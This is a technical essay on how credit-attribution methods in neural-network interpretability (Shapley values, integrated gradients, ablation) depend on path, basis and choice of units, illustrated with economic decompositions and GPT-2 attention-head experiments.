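The total credit for a group of coordinates doesn't depend on the path if no member interacts with anything outside the group. Interactions inside the group only move credit between its members. The condition on consumer prices is an example. If every income elasticity is 1, the logarithm of spending is a function of prices plus a function of the standard of living. The total credit to prices is then the same on every path, though the credit to a single price, such as that of bread, may vary.

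### Path dependence is relative to the basis

The simplest interaction is f = xy. Suppose x and y both go from 0 to 1. If x moves first, f doesn't change because y is still 0, so x gets no credit. When y then moves, f rises to 1 and y gets all the credit. If y moves first, x gets all the credit instead.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, with u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The same function becomes

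f = (u² − v²)/2

which has no term that contains both u and v. The end point is u = √2, v = 0. Every route gives u a credit of 1 and v a credit of 0, even if v wanders away from zero and comes back. The function, the reference and the actual state are the same as before, but the order no longer matters. Path dependence is thus a property of a function and a basis together.

The same approach works for any function made up only of squares, products of two coordinates and linear terms. Let H be its matrix of second derivatives, which appears in Zhang and Wang's error formula for attribution patching. If the columns of B are the new directions, the matrix of second derivatives in the new basis is BᵀHB. The interactions are its off-diagonal entries, and some B always makes them all zero.

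Many bases remove the interaction, and their scores can differ. For f = xy, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) also remove it. With p and q as the coordinates, f = 2p² − 2q², and the end point is p = ¾, q = ¼. The scores are 1.125 and −0.125 on every path. With (1, 10) and (1, −10), they are 3.025 and −2.025. So path independence doesn't identify the right basis or the right scores. Even linear effects, which have no interactions in any basis, have scores that change with the basis.

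Nonlinear changes of variables can have even larger effects, because they also change which path counts as straight. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search ads and on much cheaper content ads. Both prices double, but the share of clicks from content ads grows so much that the average price per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents. Total spending rises by $299. Along the straight line in average price and total clicks, price gets about −$2,397 of the credit for that rise. If we treat the two kinds of ad separately, the two prices together get +$150.50. Sun and Sundararajan call the separate treatment more meaningful, which is hard to dispute because both prices went up. But that argument depends on knowing what the variables mean, and researchers often don't know what directions in a network mean.

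### Nonlinear layers

In a simple MLP, the direct effect on a later linear readout is

f = Σ wₖ · σ(zₖ)

where zₖ is the input to neuron k, σ is the nonlinearity and wₖ is the neuron's weight in the readout. Each term contains one neuron, so the neurons don't interact. Neuron k gets wₖ times the change in σ(zₖ) on every route, however curved σ is. If we rotate the hidden coordinates, σ usually acts on mixtures of the new ones and they interact. This is a real advantage of the neuron basis, but it lasts only until the next nonlinear step. Later layers can make the neurons' effects depend on each other. In many current models, moreover, each MLP neuron is itself a product of two numbers computed from the layer's input, so the xy problem arises inside every neuron.

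The split of credit among the directions that feed into the layer can depend on the path. Consider a neuron that outputs x + y − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y go from 0 to 1 one at a time, whichever moves last gets all the credit, as with xy. In a basis with x + y as one coordinate and x − y as the other, x + y always gets all of it. We can therefore remove the interaction for one neuron by making the direction it reads a coordinate. But an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If the neurons read more distinct directions than there are coordinates, no single basis can remove all the interactions.

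### Products inside attention

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it is a sum of terms qᵢkᵢ, each of the form xy. If both vectors start at zero and change one at a time, the one that changes last is credited with the whole score. Rotating each pair (qᵢ, kᵢ) would remove the path dependence. But each new unit would combine part of a query at one token position with part of a key at another, and it's unclear what such a unit would explain.

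A head also multiplies its attention weights by value vectors. Even without the step that makes the weights sum to 1, its output contains products of a query, a key and a value coordinate. No change of basis removes the interactions from a product of three variables xyz, because writing it as a sum of functions of single directions takes four directions, and a basis of three-dimensional space has only three.

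Attribution graphs avoid the problem by freezing the attention patterns computed on the prompt. This corresponds to a route that changes the patterns first and the values last, but leaves out the credit for the patterns. In the wage example, it would be like reporting that schooling explains 2 without reporting how much the return explains.

Kamath and colleagues instead credit pairs of features, so they don't have to divide a product between its factors. Investment analysts similarly report a separate term for the joint effect of changing how much they invest in each type of asset and changing the returns on it. In attention, the joint term seems to yield insight because it identifies which feature at one position matched which feature at another, although Sun and Sundararajan dismiss the investment term as yielding none. The pairs still depend on the dictionary that supplies the features.

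Researchers can measure how much the order of two units matters by running the model with all four combinations of their clean values (a, b) and corrupted values (a′, b′):

m(a, b) − m(a′, b) − m(a, b′) + m(a′, b′)

The interaction between two units is the difference between one unit's credit when it changes last and its credit when it changes first, with everything else fixed. It is −1 for the earlier example m = a + b − ab, where either unit can produce the full output. Testing all 325 pairs of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with the other heads kept at their clean values, would take 352 runs per pair of prompts. Finding zero for every pair wouldn't rule out interactions that appear only when three or more heads change.

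## Do Shapley values remove the dependence?

When the credit for a change depends on the order of the steps, one can average the credit over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule of this kind in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. The rule removes the dependence on order, but someone must first decide what the units are and what it means to switch one off, and both decisions can change the scores.

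### Averaging over every order

Call the units *players*, and let v(S) be the outcome when the players in the set S are on and all the others are off. The *Shapley value* of player i is the average change in the outcome when i switches on, taken over all orders. Many orders have the same set of players before i, so we can add up over sets instead:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

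Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum covers every set S without i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i. With three players, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both other players, and 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one other player.

In the earlier example, a firm's spending on a foreign good rises by 86. The amount bought gets a credit of 1 if it changes first, 12 if only the price has changed before it, 1.5 if only the exchange rate has, and 18 if it changes last. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 1/3 + 12/6 + 1.5/6 + 18/3, or about 8.6. The price gets 62.3 and the exchange rate 15.1, so the three values add up to 86.

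The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Adding-up:** the scores sum to the difference between the outcome with every player on and the outcome with every player off.
- **Dummy:** a player that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players with the same effect in every situation get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if the outcome is the sum of two other outcomes, each player's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

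This is a strong argument for the rule once v is fixed. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) that researchers define v in many ways and get very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

### What it means to switch a player off

Economists face this choice when they measure how much each source of income contributes to inequality. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, based a general framework for such questions on the Shapley value. The analyst removes the sources in every possible order and averages each source's effect on an inequality index. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, recommend this approach for decompositions that depend on the order in which inputs are set to zero.

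In *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, Sastre and Trannoy (2000) applied Shapley values to British household incomes in 1995. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same income and rises with inequality. They switched off income sources in two ways. One removes the income from that source altogether, and the other gives every household the average income from that source, which removes only the inequality.

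| A source that is off | Earnings | Capital income | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Pays every household the average | 83.6% | 11.8% | 4.6% |

The first method attributes most of the inequality to capital income, and the second attributes most of it to earnings. In American data, the first method gave earnings a negative contribution. The two methods are the economists' versions of zero ablation and mean ablation, and averaging over orders does not reconcile their results.

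In machine learning, switching a feature off can also mean averaging the model's output over all data points that share the values of the features that are still on. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can give credit to a variable that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model computes y², and we want to explain its output of 25 at x = 5, y = 5. In nearly all the other data, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5. Only one data point has x = 5, so fixing x alone raises the average to 25, as does fixing y alone. The two variables therefore share the increase of 22.5 equally, although x isn't in the formula. In a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten variables, the other seven also received credit.

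Ablation experiments usually avoid this problem because they overwrite activations directly. A unit that the rest of the network ignores then gets zero.

### Recoding and mixing

Shapley values stay the same under some changes of description. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that they don't change if we recode each variable separately, as when we convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The recoding can be nonlinear, as long as it is smooth and reversible. It only relabels the values of each variable, so every v(S) is unchanged.

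Integrated gradients doesn't have this property for nonlinear recodings. For f = xy², with x and y both going from 0 to 1, the method gives x a score of 1/3 and y a score of 2/3. If we replace y² with a new variable z, the function becomes xz and each variable gets 1/2. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases, because f stays at 0 until both variables have changed.

Shapley values can still change when a new basis mixes the variables. For a linear effect with a reference of zero, a coordinate makes the same contribution in every order, so its Shapley value is its value times its weight. The activation (3, 1) with weights (1, 2) therefore still gets scores of 3 and 2 along the usual axes, and 6 and −1 along the rotated ones. Averaging over orders leaves these scores unchanged, so the basis dependence is as large as before.

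### Splitting a unit

The choice of units matters even more when effects are nonlinear. In the earlier example, two units, A and B, can each produce the full output alone, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A can also be described as two units, A₁ and A₂.

If A₁ and A₂ can each produce the output alone, then A₁, A₂ and B are interchangeable and get 1/3 each, so A's parts get 2/3 in total. If A₁ and A₂ can produce the output only together, B gets the credit except in the third of orders where both parts come before it, so B gets 2/3 and A's parts get 1/3 in total.

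More generally, if A has n parts and any k of them suffice, B gets

k / (n + 1)

because B is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of A's parts before it, up to n. With nine parts, B's score can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which can have the same effect. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4, and another dictionary represents it as two features with activations of 2 that write in the same direction. A later unit produces its full output whenever its input exceeds a threshold, and feature B alone is enough to exceed it. With a threshold of 1, either part of A is also enough, so splitting A raises its total credit from 1/2 to 2/3. With a threshold of 3, both parts are needed when B is absent, so the total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In each case, the split changes neither the activation vector nor the network.

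Splitting a feature causes a problem when several of the parts are active at once and the score covers a nonlinear effect. If only one of the narrower features is active on the prompt and the reference is zero, the other stays at zero and gets no credit. On a direct edge in a frozen attribution graph, the effect is linear, so the scores of the two parts sum to the original score.

A change of basis can cause the same problem without adding any coordinates. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit-scoring model with three inputs: payments less than three months overdue, payments more than three months overdue, and income. The example customer has values of 0, 40 and 20, and the reference is zero for all three. The model is so steep that either the 40 payments more than three months overdue or the income alone moves the predicted probability of default from about 0 to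 about 1. These two inputs therefore get Shapley values of 1/2 each, and payments less than three months overdue get 0.

A lender could record the same information as the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months overdue. Both are 40, and either alone is enough to move the prediction to 1. The two payment variables get 1/3 each, so their total rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and income falls to 1/3, even though the customer and the predictions have not changed.

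Amoukou and colleagues found a similar effect for categorical variables, which statisticians often replace with several yes-or-no variables. In their simulations, the sum of the yes-or-no variables' Shapley values often had a different sign from the Shapley value of the original variable. The sign also depended on whether they left one category out, and the Shapley values of the other variables changed too.

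Sastre and Trannoy's British data show how large the effect can be. The table gives the share of inequality attributed to transfers, such as pensions and benefits, as they divided the remaining income into more parts.

| Other players | Off means no income | Off means average income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and capital income combined | 47.2% | 5.5% |
| Earnings, capital income | 14.2% | 4.6% |
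| Wages, self-employment, capital income | −2.5% | 4.1% |

Under the first method, transfers go from accounting for nearly half of all inequality to slightly reducing it, even though their definition hasn't changed. This is probably because the first source to switch on gets credit for all the inequality in its own distribution. Transfers come first in half of the orders when there are two players but only in a quarter when there are four. Under the second method, every household already has the average income from the other sources, so coming first matters less. Sastre and Trannoy recommend the second method largely because it is more stable.

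### Treating a group as one player

If splitting a unit causes the problem, we can treat all its parts as one player that is either entirely on or entirely off. This gives the *group Shapley value*. In the credit example, the two payment variables form one group and income forms the other, so each group gets 1/2 however the lender records late payments. Chen and colleagues prove that no reversible transformation inside a group, even a nonlinear one, changes the group Shapley values. This holds because the model receives either all of the group's actual values or all of its reference values, and both are the same in any description.

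For a dictionary, this works only if the directions outside the group stay the same. Otherwise, switching the group off can remove a different part of the activation, as in the earlier example where a block's summed score fell from 5 to 3.

Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, show that the rule is the only one that satisfies the four axioms for a given set of groups. They apply it to a model of why China and the United States differ in how efficiently they allocate capital among firms. They consider it reasonable to assume that the groups are known in many economic applications. In their model, for example, each parameter belongs to a component such as uncertainty or the cost of adjusting investment. A neural network doesn't come with such groups. Researchers can group features that respond to similar text, as Ameisen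 and colleagues did with "Digital", but grouping them by their effects on later units may give different groups. Regrouping some players can change the score of a player outside the group, as the figures for transfers show.

Other rules divide a group's credit among its members as well. The *Owen value* averages only over orders in which the members of each group come one after another. For the split unit, B then comes either before both parts of A or after both, so B gets 1/2 whether the output needs one part or two, and each part of A gets 1/4. Sastre and Trannoy object that the Owen value still evaluates odd combinations, such as all market income plus some of the transfers. They prefer the *nested Shapley value*, which first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members.

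Both rules make a member's score independent of how finely the other groups are divided. But they need a hierarchy of groups, and Sastre and Trannoy conclude that the economic links between income sources are hard to reduce to a hierarchy. They propose three hierarchies and leave the choice to the analyst. The units of a language model are probably no easier to arrange, since an attention head can be grouped with some heads by layer and with others by function.

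Chen and colleagues also show that integrated gradients, which economists know as the Aumann-Shapley rule, gives a group the same total after any linear mixing within it. With ordinary Shapley values, the total can change, as the credit example shows.

### When the two references disagree

In the wage example, averaging over orders gives schooling a credit of 3, halfway between 2 and 4, which seems a fair compromise. Quintero and colleagues object that the average hides the disagreement when the two reference groups give opposite signs. A small positive average can come from two small positive numbers or from a large positive and a large negative one, and a researcher would want to distinguish these cases.

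The same thing can happen in a circuit. In the earlier metric m = a + 3b − 2ab, where a's effect is +1 or −1 depending on b, the Shapley value of a is 0, the same as for a unit that does nothing. Under the dummy axiom, an irrelevant unit gets a score of zero, but relevant units can also score zero.

A researcher can report both effects along with their average, which requires no extra computation because the average is calculated from them. The average then shows only how to divide the total if there is no reason to prefer either order. With more than two units, each unit has an effect for every combination of the others, and the researcher can report the range of these effects.

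### Query, key and value as three players

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat an attention head's query, key and value as three players. Each is on when it comes from the clean prompt and off when it comes from the corrupted one, so there are eight combinations per head. For each combination, they measure how closely the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two candidate answers. The query's share is

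φ_Q = ⅓[S_Q − S_∅] + ⅙[S_QK − S_K] + ⅙[S_QV − S_V] + ⅓[S_QKV − S_KV]

where S_QK, for example, is the alignment when the query and key are clean and the value is corrupted. The three shares add up to the change in the head's alignment between the two prompts.

They tested this on the task that Wang and colleagues' circuit performs. Heads that copy the right name to the output got most of their credit through queries, while heads that steer those heads away from the wrong name got most of theirs through keys. This partly fills the gap that frozen attention patterns leave in attribution graphs.

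Because the players are whole vectors, the rewrites of a head's weights that mix query, key or value coordinates don't affect these shares, but the shares still depend on the choice of players. Suppose a head's output is the product qkv, and all three factors go from 0 to 1. The query, key and value each get 1/3. If we treat the attention pattern as one player instead of separating the query from the key, the value gets 1/2. Saurez and colleagues use the shares to weight the edges into each head, so the choice of players also affects their edge scores.

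### All combinations of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on the same task with ten heads from the circuit switched on or off in all 1,024 combinations. They switched a head off by replacing its output with an average. They repeated this for five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

These runs are enough to compute the ten Shapley values, but Aghilar and colleagues instead compared each head's effect across all 512 combinations of the other nine, which is more informative. The table gives the results for five heads. A positive number means the head helps the model prefer the right name. Head 9.6 is the head numbered 6 in layer 9.

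| Head | Effect with the other nine off | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 |
| 8.6 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 |
| 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 9.9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 as nearly invisible to patching one head at a time. That is fair for the first two, but head 10.0 has an effect of −0.235, similar in size to the 0.222 of another head that they don't describe this way. Their single-head test switches one head on while the other nine are off. The results don't show that switching one head off in an otherwise intact model would miss these heads. Wang and colleagues had already identified all three as part of the circuit.

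Four of the ten heads help in some combinations and hurt in others, the situation Quintero and colleagues warn about. An average for head 9.6 would combine an effect of −1.214 with effects no larger than 0.191, and its sign would be a poor guide to whether the head helps or hurts in any particular state of the model.

When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, the effect of head 8.6 with all the other players off fell from 0.467 (nine other heads off) to 0.017 (25 other heads off). Adding players also changes the reference, because the reference state has every player ablated, including the added heads.

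Exact enumeration soon becomes impractical because each extra head doubles the number of combinations. With 26 heads there are about 67 million, which would take about 2.6 years to run at the speed of the ten-head experiment. With all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, there are about 2 × 10⁴³.

Researchers can instead sample random orders and average the results. Each order gives one effect per player and takes one more run than there are players. This is feasible for a few hundred heads, but for the MLP neurons in the models that Li and Subramani studied, even a single order would take more than 229,000 runs per prompt. Grouping the neurons reduces the number of runs, but the scores then depend on the groups.

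## Which attribution rules give consistent answers in every basis?

Scores averaged over orders still change with the basis. A weaker requirement is that a researcher who knows the scores in one basis can work them out in any other. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, and under a few standard axioms it is the only rule that does.

### Invariance and consistency

A score is *invariant* if it is the same in every basis. The total effect is invariant, but the score of a single direction usually isn't. Scores are *consistent* if knowing them in one basis lets us calculate them in any other. For example, the components of a ship's velocity change when we rotate the axes, but we can calculate the new components from the old ones.

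For integrated gradients, let δ = a − a′ be the change in activation and let ḡ be the average gradient along the straight line from a′ to a. A basis divides δ into pieces, one along each direction. For example, the usual axes divide (3, 1) into (3, 0) and (0, 1). The score of a piece c is

score(c) = ḡ · c

We can compute the average gradient ḡ once and then score the pieces of any basis without running the network again. Halving a piece halves its score. If every coordinate of the change δ is nonzero, we can recover ḡ from the scores in one basis by dividing each score by the change in its coordinate. A coordinate that doesn't change scores zero whatever its average gradient, so we can't recover ḡ from the scores in that case and need to have saved it.

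Shapley values don't have this property. Take f = x²y, with x and y both going from 0 to 1. At the point (α, α) on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope is 2α² in x and α² in y. Averaging these slopes along the line gives the integrated gradients scores, 2/3 for x and 1/3 for y. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, as they were for xy² in the previous section.

The same change, (1, 1), can also be split into (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1). The first piece is half of x's old piece, and integrated gradients gives it 1/3, half of x's old score. Adding this piece first doesn't change f, because y is still 0, and adding it last raises f from 1/4 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0 and 3/4, which is 3/8. Half of x's old Shapley value would be 1/4.

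| Function and rule | Pieces (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Pieces (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x²y, integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x²y, Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 5/8 |
| xy, integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| xy, Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |

No formula can convert Shapley values from the first basis to the second, because the functions xy and x²y have the same Shapley values in the first basis but different ones in the second.

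For xy, the two rules agree in both bases. Sun and Sundararajan prove that they agree for every start and end point only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part (in which no variable has a power above 1) and functions of single variables. But a function can lose this form after a change of basis. For f = xyz, with each variable going from 0 to 1, both rules give each variable 1/3. If we split the changes in x and y as before and leave z alone, z's Shapley value rises to 5/12, while its integrated gradients score stays at 1/3. The product of a query, a key and a value coordinate has the form xyz, so even if the two rules agree inside an attention head, they may disagree after a change of basis.

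### Cost sharing

Integrated gradients comes from a method in economics for sharing costs, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1974. Suppose several departments of a firm each order a quantity of their own product from a shared factory, and the firm has to divide the factory's costs among them. The method scales production up from zero, keeping the proportions between the products fixed, and averages each product's marginal cost along the way. Each department then pays its product's average marginal cost times the quantity it ordered. Replacing quantities with activations and cost with the metric gives integrated gradients with a reference of zero.

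The method is also a limiting case of the Shapley value. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) treats every unit of every product as a separate player. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same construction for a model's inputs. If we divide the changes in x and y into m equal steps each and treat each step as a player, the total Shapley value of x's steps for x²y is

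(4m − 1) / (6m)

This is 1/2 for one step, 7/12 for two and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of steps grows. With many small steps, a random order usually raises x and y at about the same rate, so the path stays close to the straight line. Splitting only one unit can move credit towards or away from it, as the previous section showed, but splitting every unit equally finely leads to integrated gradients.

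Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices Under a Set of Axioms*, start from axioms that allow both Aumann-Shapley prices and plain marginal cost prices. If they also require the prices to cover the total cost, only Aumann-Shapley prices remain. A marginal cost price uses only the gradient at the final state, as attribution patching does when it takes the gradient from the actual run. Those scores are also consistent, because the method multiplies each piece by the same gradient vector. Consistency therefore singles out integrated gradients only if we also require the scores to sum to the total.

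### Friedman's theorem

Friedman (2004) shows in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that any rule that never charges a negative amount and satisfies the standard axioms of adding-up, linearity and dummy is a weighted average of path rules, possibly infinitely many. Each path runs from zero to the actual orders and never decreases in any coordinate. The paths and weights may depend on the orders but not on the cost function. The theorem covers smooth cost functions that are zero when nobody orders anything and never fall when an order grows.

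Integrated gradients attributes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value instead averages equally over the shortest paths along the edges of the box that has the baseline and input at opposite corners. Both methods satisfy the axioms, as does any weighted average of the two.

Machine-learning researchers at first applied the theorem directly to neural networks, but *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that this was a mistake. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so scores can be negative. Paths that backtrack then satisfy the same axioms, including the path that gave schooling a credit of 20 in the wage example. The paper repairs the result by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires every score to be nonnegative if the function never falls as any coordinate moves from its reference value to its actual value.

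The proof for smooth networks adds a linear function to the network, steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear function's scores. The paper also extends the result to networks with kinks, such as those using ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), provided the paths don't run along the kinks.

### A fifth axiom and its proof

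Apollo Research's 2024 post *Interpretability* proposed a further axiom to choose among the paths. In the aligned basis, whose first direction points along the activation, the axiom requires that direction to get all the credit and the others none. Apollo Research argues that the other directions can't have influenced anything because they aren't active.

The post then sketches a proof that only the straight line satisfies this axiom. In two dimensions, let u be the distance travelled along the line from the reference to the activation, and let v be the distance from that line. The proof uses the function

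f = u · exp(−v²)

On the straight line, v is always 0, so u gets all the credit. On any other path, v moves away from 0 and comes back, so it gets some credit. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), for example, the total change in f is √2, or about 1.41, of which u gets 1.21 and v gets 0.20.

The sketch has two gaps. First, the axiom as worded doesn't exclude the other rules. In the aligned basis, the reference and the activation differ only in the first coordinate. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out, a path without backtracking gives zero attribution to any coordinate that has the same value at both ends. So if we recompute Shapley values in the aligned basis, the first direction gets all the attribution, as the axiom requires. The proof needs the stronger assumption that a rule follows the same curve through activation space in every basis.

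The second gap concerns averages of paths, where positive credit for v from one path could cancel negative credit from another. To rule this out, the sketch relies on the claim that paths without backtracking never give negative credit. But a path that doesn't backtrack in one basis may backtrack in another. On the route above, x and y only rise, while x − y rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Only the straight line avoids backtracking in every basis.

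If every original coordinate moves only towards its final value, u never falls. Its credit is the sum of its small increases, each multiplied by exp(−v²), which is less than 1 whenever the path is off the line. On every path except the straight line, u's credit is therefore less than the total, and the combined credit of the directions perpendicular to the line is positive, so it can't cancel when averaged over paths.

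A simpler proof assumes consistency directly and doesn't mention paths. Assume that in every basis, the score of a piece is its dot product with one fixed vector, which may depend on the function, the reference and the actual state. Consider (2x + y)³, again with x and y going from 0 to 1. This function doesn't change along the direction (1, −2). In a basis that contains that direction, the dummy axiom gives it a score of zero, so the fixed vector must be a multiple of (2, 1). The function rises by 27, so by adding-up the vector is (18, 9). Hence x gets 18 and y gets 9. (The Shapley values would be 17 and 10.)

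We can now write x²y in terms of such cubes:

x²y = [(2x + y)³ − 2(x + y)³ − 6x³ + y³] / 6

The same argument gives x and y a score of 4 each for (x + y)³. By linearity, x gets (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3 and y gets (9 − 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3, which are the integrated gradients scores. Every polynomial is a sum of powers like these, so the axioms determine its scores. The result extends to other smooth functions only if the scores converge when polynomials approximate the function.

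*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves a related theorem using an axiom called *proportionality*. Under this axiom, if a function depends only on the sum of its coordinates and the reference is zero, each coordinate's score must be proportional to its value. Proportionality follows from consistency and the dummy axiom, because moving an amount from one coordinate to another leaves the sum unchanged.

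### What the axiom leaves open

A consistent rule lets us translate scores between bases, but it gives no reason to prefer one basis. On any single input, the aligned basis still assigns the entire score to the activation's direction. Apollo Research calls this result trivial in the discussion below the post. Apollo developed its Local Interaction Basis to find directions that a network reuses on many inputs.

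Finding directions that matter on many inputs requires combining scores over a dataset, which can make the result depend on the basis. Apollo Research takes the square root of the sum of squared scores, after finding that positive and negative contributions could cancel in another approach. Suppose a later unit applies weights (1, 2) and we compare two datasets.

| Activations | Combined scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Combined scores for (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
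|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 1) | 3.16, 2.83 | 2.00, 4.24 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 1) | 3.16, 2.83 | 2.83, 4.24 |

The two datasets have the same combined scores in the first basis but not in the second, even though the effect is linear. A plain average of the scores would avoid this if the researcher also stored the average product of every coordinate's change with every coordinate's average gradient, but positive and negative scores would cancel in the average. The combined scores also no longer add up to the total, as the post acknowledges.

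The post also offers no principled way to choose the reference. Using the dataset average, which seems natural, can give the same unit two different references when researchers trace credit through several layers. For example, if a unit's input is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, its average input is 0. A ReLU turns that average into 0, but the unit's average output is ½. The scores into the unit therefore add up to its output's change from 0, while the scores in the next layer are based on that output's change from ½.

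The axiom covers only linear changes of coordinates. A nonlinear change bends the straight line and can alter the scores, as it did when y² became a separate variable.

### Objections to adding-up and to gradients near the reference

One commenter on the post rejects the adding-up requirement and doubts that any sensible rule satisfies it. Apollo Research replies that scores without some normalisation hardly count as attributions, but says it isn't very confident about this. The commenter's view is somewhat persuasive when units are redundant, as in the earlier example where either of two units can produce the full output. Scores of ½ each divide the total reasonably but don't predict the result of replacing either unit. If the aim is to predict the effects of interventions, there is little reason to require adding-up.

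Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object for a different reason. They show that any rule that satisfies the adding-up, dummy and linearity axioms gives scores equal to gradient times change plus a remainder, and that for a suitably continuous rule, the function's curvature limits the remainder. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and may pass on the known faults of gradient times input to every rule that satisfies them. But the axioms make rules similar only when the function is nearly linear, because otherwise the remainder can be large. For x²y at (1, 1), gradient times change gives 2 and 1, three times the integrated gradients scores.

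Their alternative keeps only linearity among these axioms. In its simplest form, it scores a coordinate by fixing it at its actual value and averaging the output as the others range from 0 to 1. For x²y at (1, 1), this gives x a score of 1/2 and y a score of 1/3. These scores don't add up to 1, and they depend on the basis because the average is taken over a box with sides along the axes.

The same commenter sees no reason to care about the gradient at the reference, which contributes to integrated gradients as much as the gradient at the actual state. An example shows how much the states in between can matter:

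f = x + y + 12x(1 − x)y

The last term is zero whenever x is 0 or 1, so switching x from 0 to 1 raises f by exactly 1 whether y is 0 or 1, and switching y from 0 to 1 does the same whether x is 0 or 1. The two units therefore have equal effects in every on-off experiment and equal Shapley values. But integrated gradients gives x a score of −1 and y a score of 3, because the last term affects the gradients when x is between 0 and 1.

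If x and y are the right units and are always fully on or fully off, these scores are misleading. But which states count as partly on depends on the basis. If we split the change into (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), an on-off experiment includes the state (1/2, 1), where f is 4.5. Every state off the straight line appears in an on-off experiment in some basis. A researcher must justify the units before ignoring partly-on states, and the resulting scores will not be consistent across bases.

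A third objection is that integrated gradients is slower than ablation. Apollo Research answers that, for two layers with d units each, ablation needs about d² runs to score every pair, whereas integrated gradients needs about d backward passes for each step along the path. This comparison is fair if every edge needs its own run, as when a researcher measures each edge's effect on the final output. But if the researcher only wants to measure effects on the next layer's activations, ablating each source once shows the changes in all the targets, which takes d runs, fewer than integrated gradients needs.

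### Changing units and increasing an activation

Economists use two further axioms to choose between Aumann-Shapley prices and Shapley values. One of them, *affine scale invariance*, requires scores to stay the same when the units or zero point of one coordinate change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, this means that a path rule uses a path of the same shape, apart from stretching, for every pair of end points. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy the axiom. It is much weaker than consistency across bases because it doesn't cover changes of basis that mix coordinates.

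If a function never falls as a coordinate rises, *demand monotonicity* requires that raising the coordinate's actual value, with everything else fixed, doesn't lower its score. Shapley values satisfy this axiom, but integrated gradients doesn't. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two rules on the minimum of x and y, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. If y = 1 and x rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1, but x's score falls from 0.9 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5. When x and y are equal, the whole straight-line path from the reference lies on a kink, so integrated gradients is undefined.

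*Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (1999) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Among rules that satisfy linearity and dummy, only averages over orders, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Only Aumann-Shapley prices also satisfy scale invariance and the economists' version of proportionality. None of these rules satisfies both demand monotonicity and proportionality. Since proportionality follows from consistency, a rule that adds up and is consistent in every basis must sometimes lower a unit's score when the unit's activation rises, even if the unit only ever helps.

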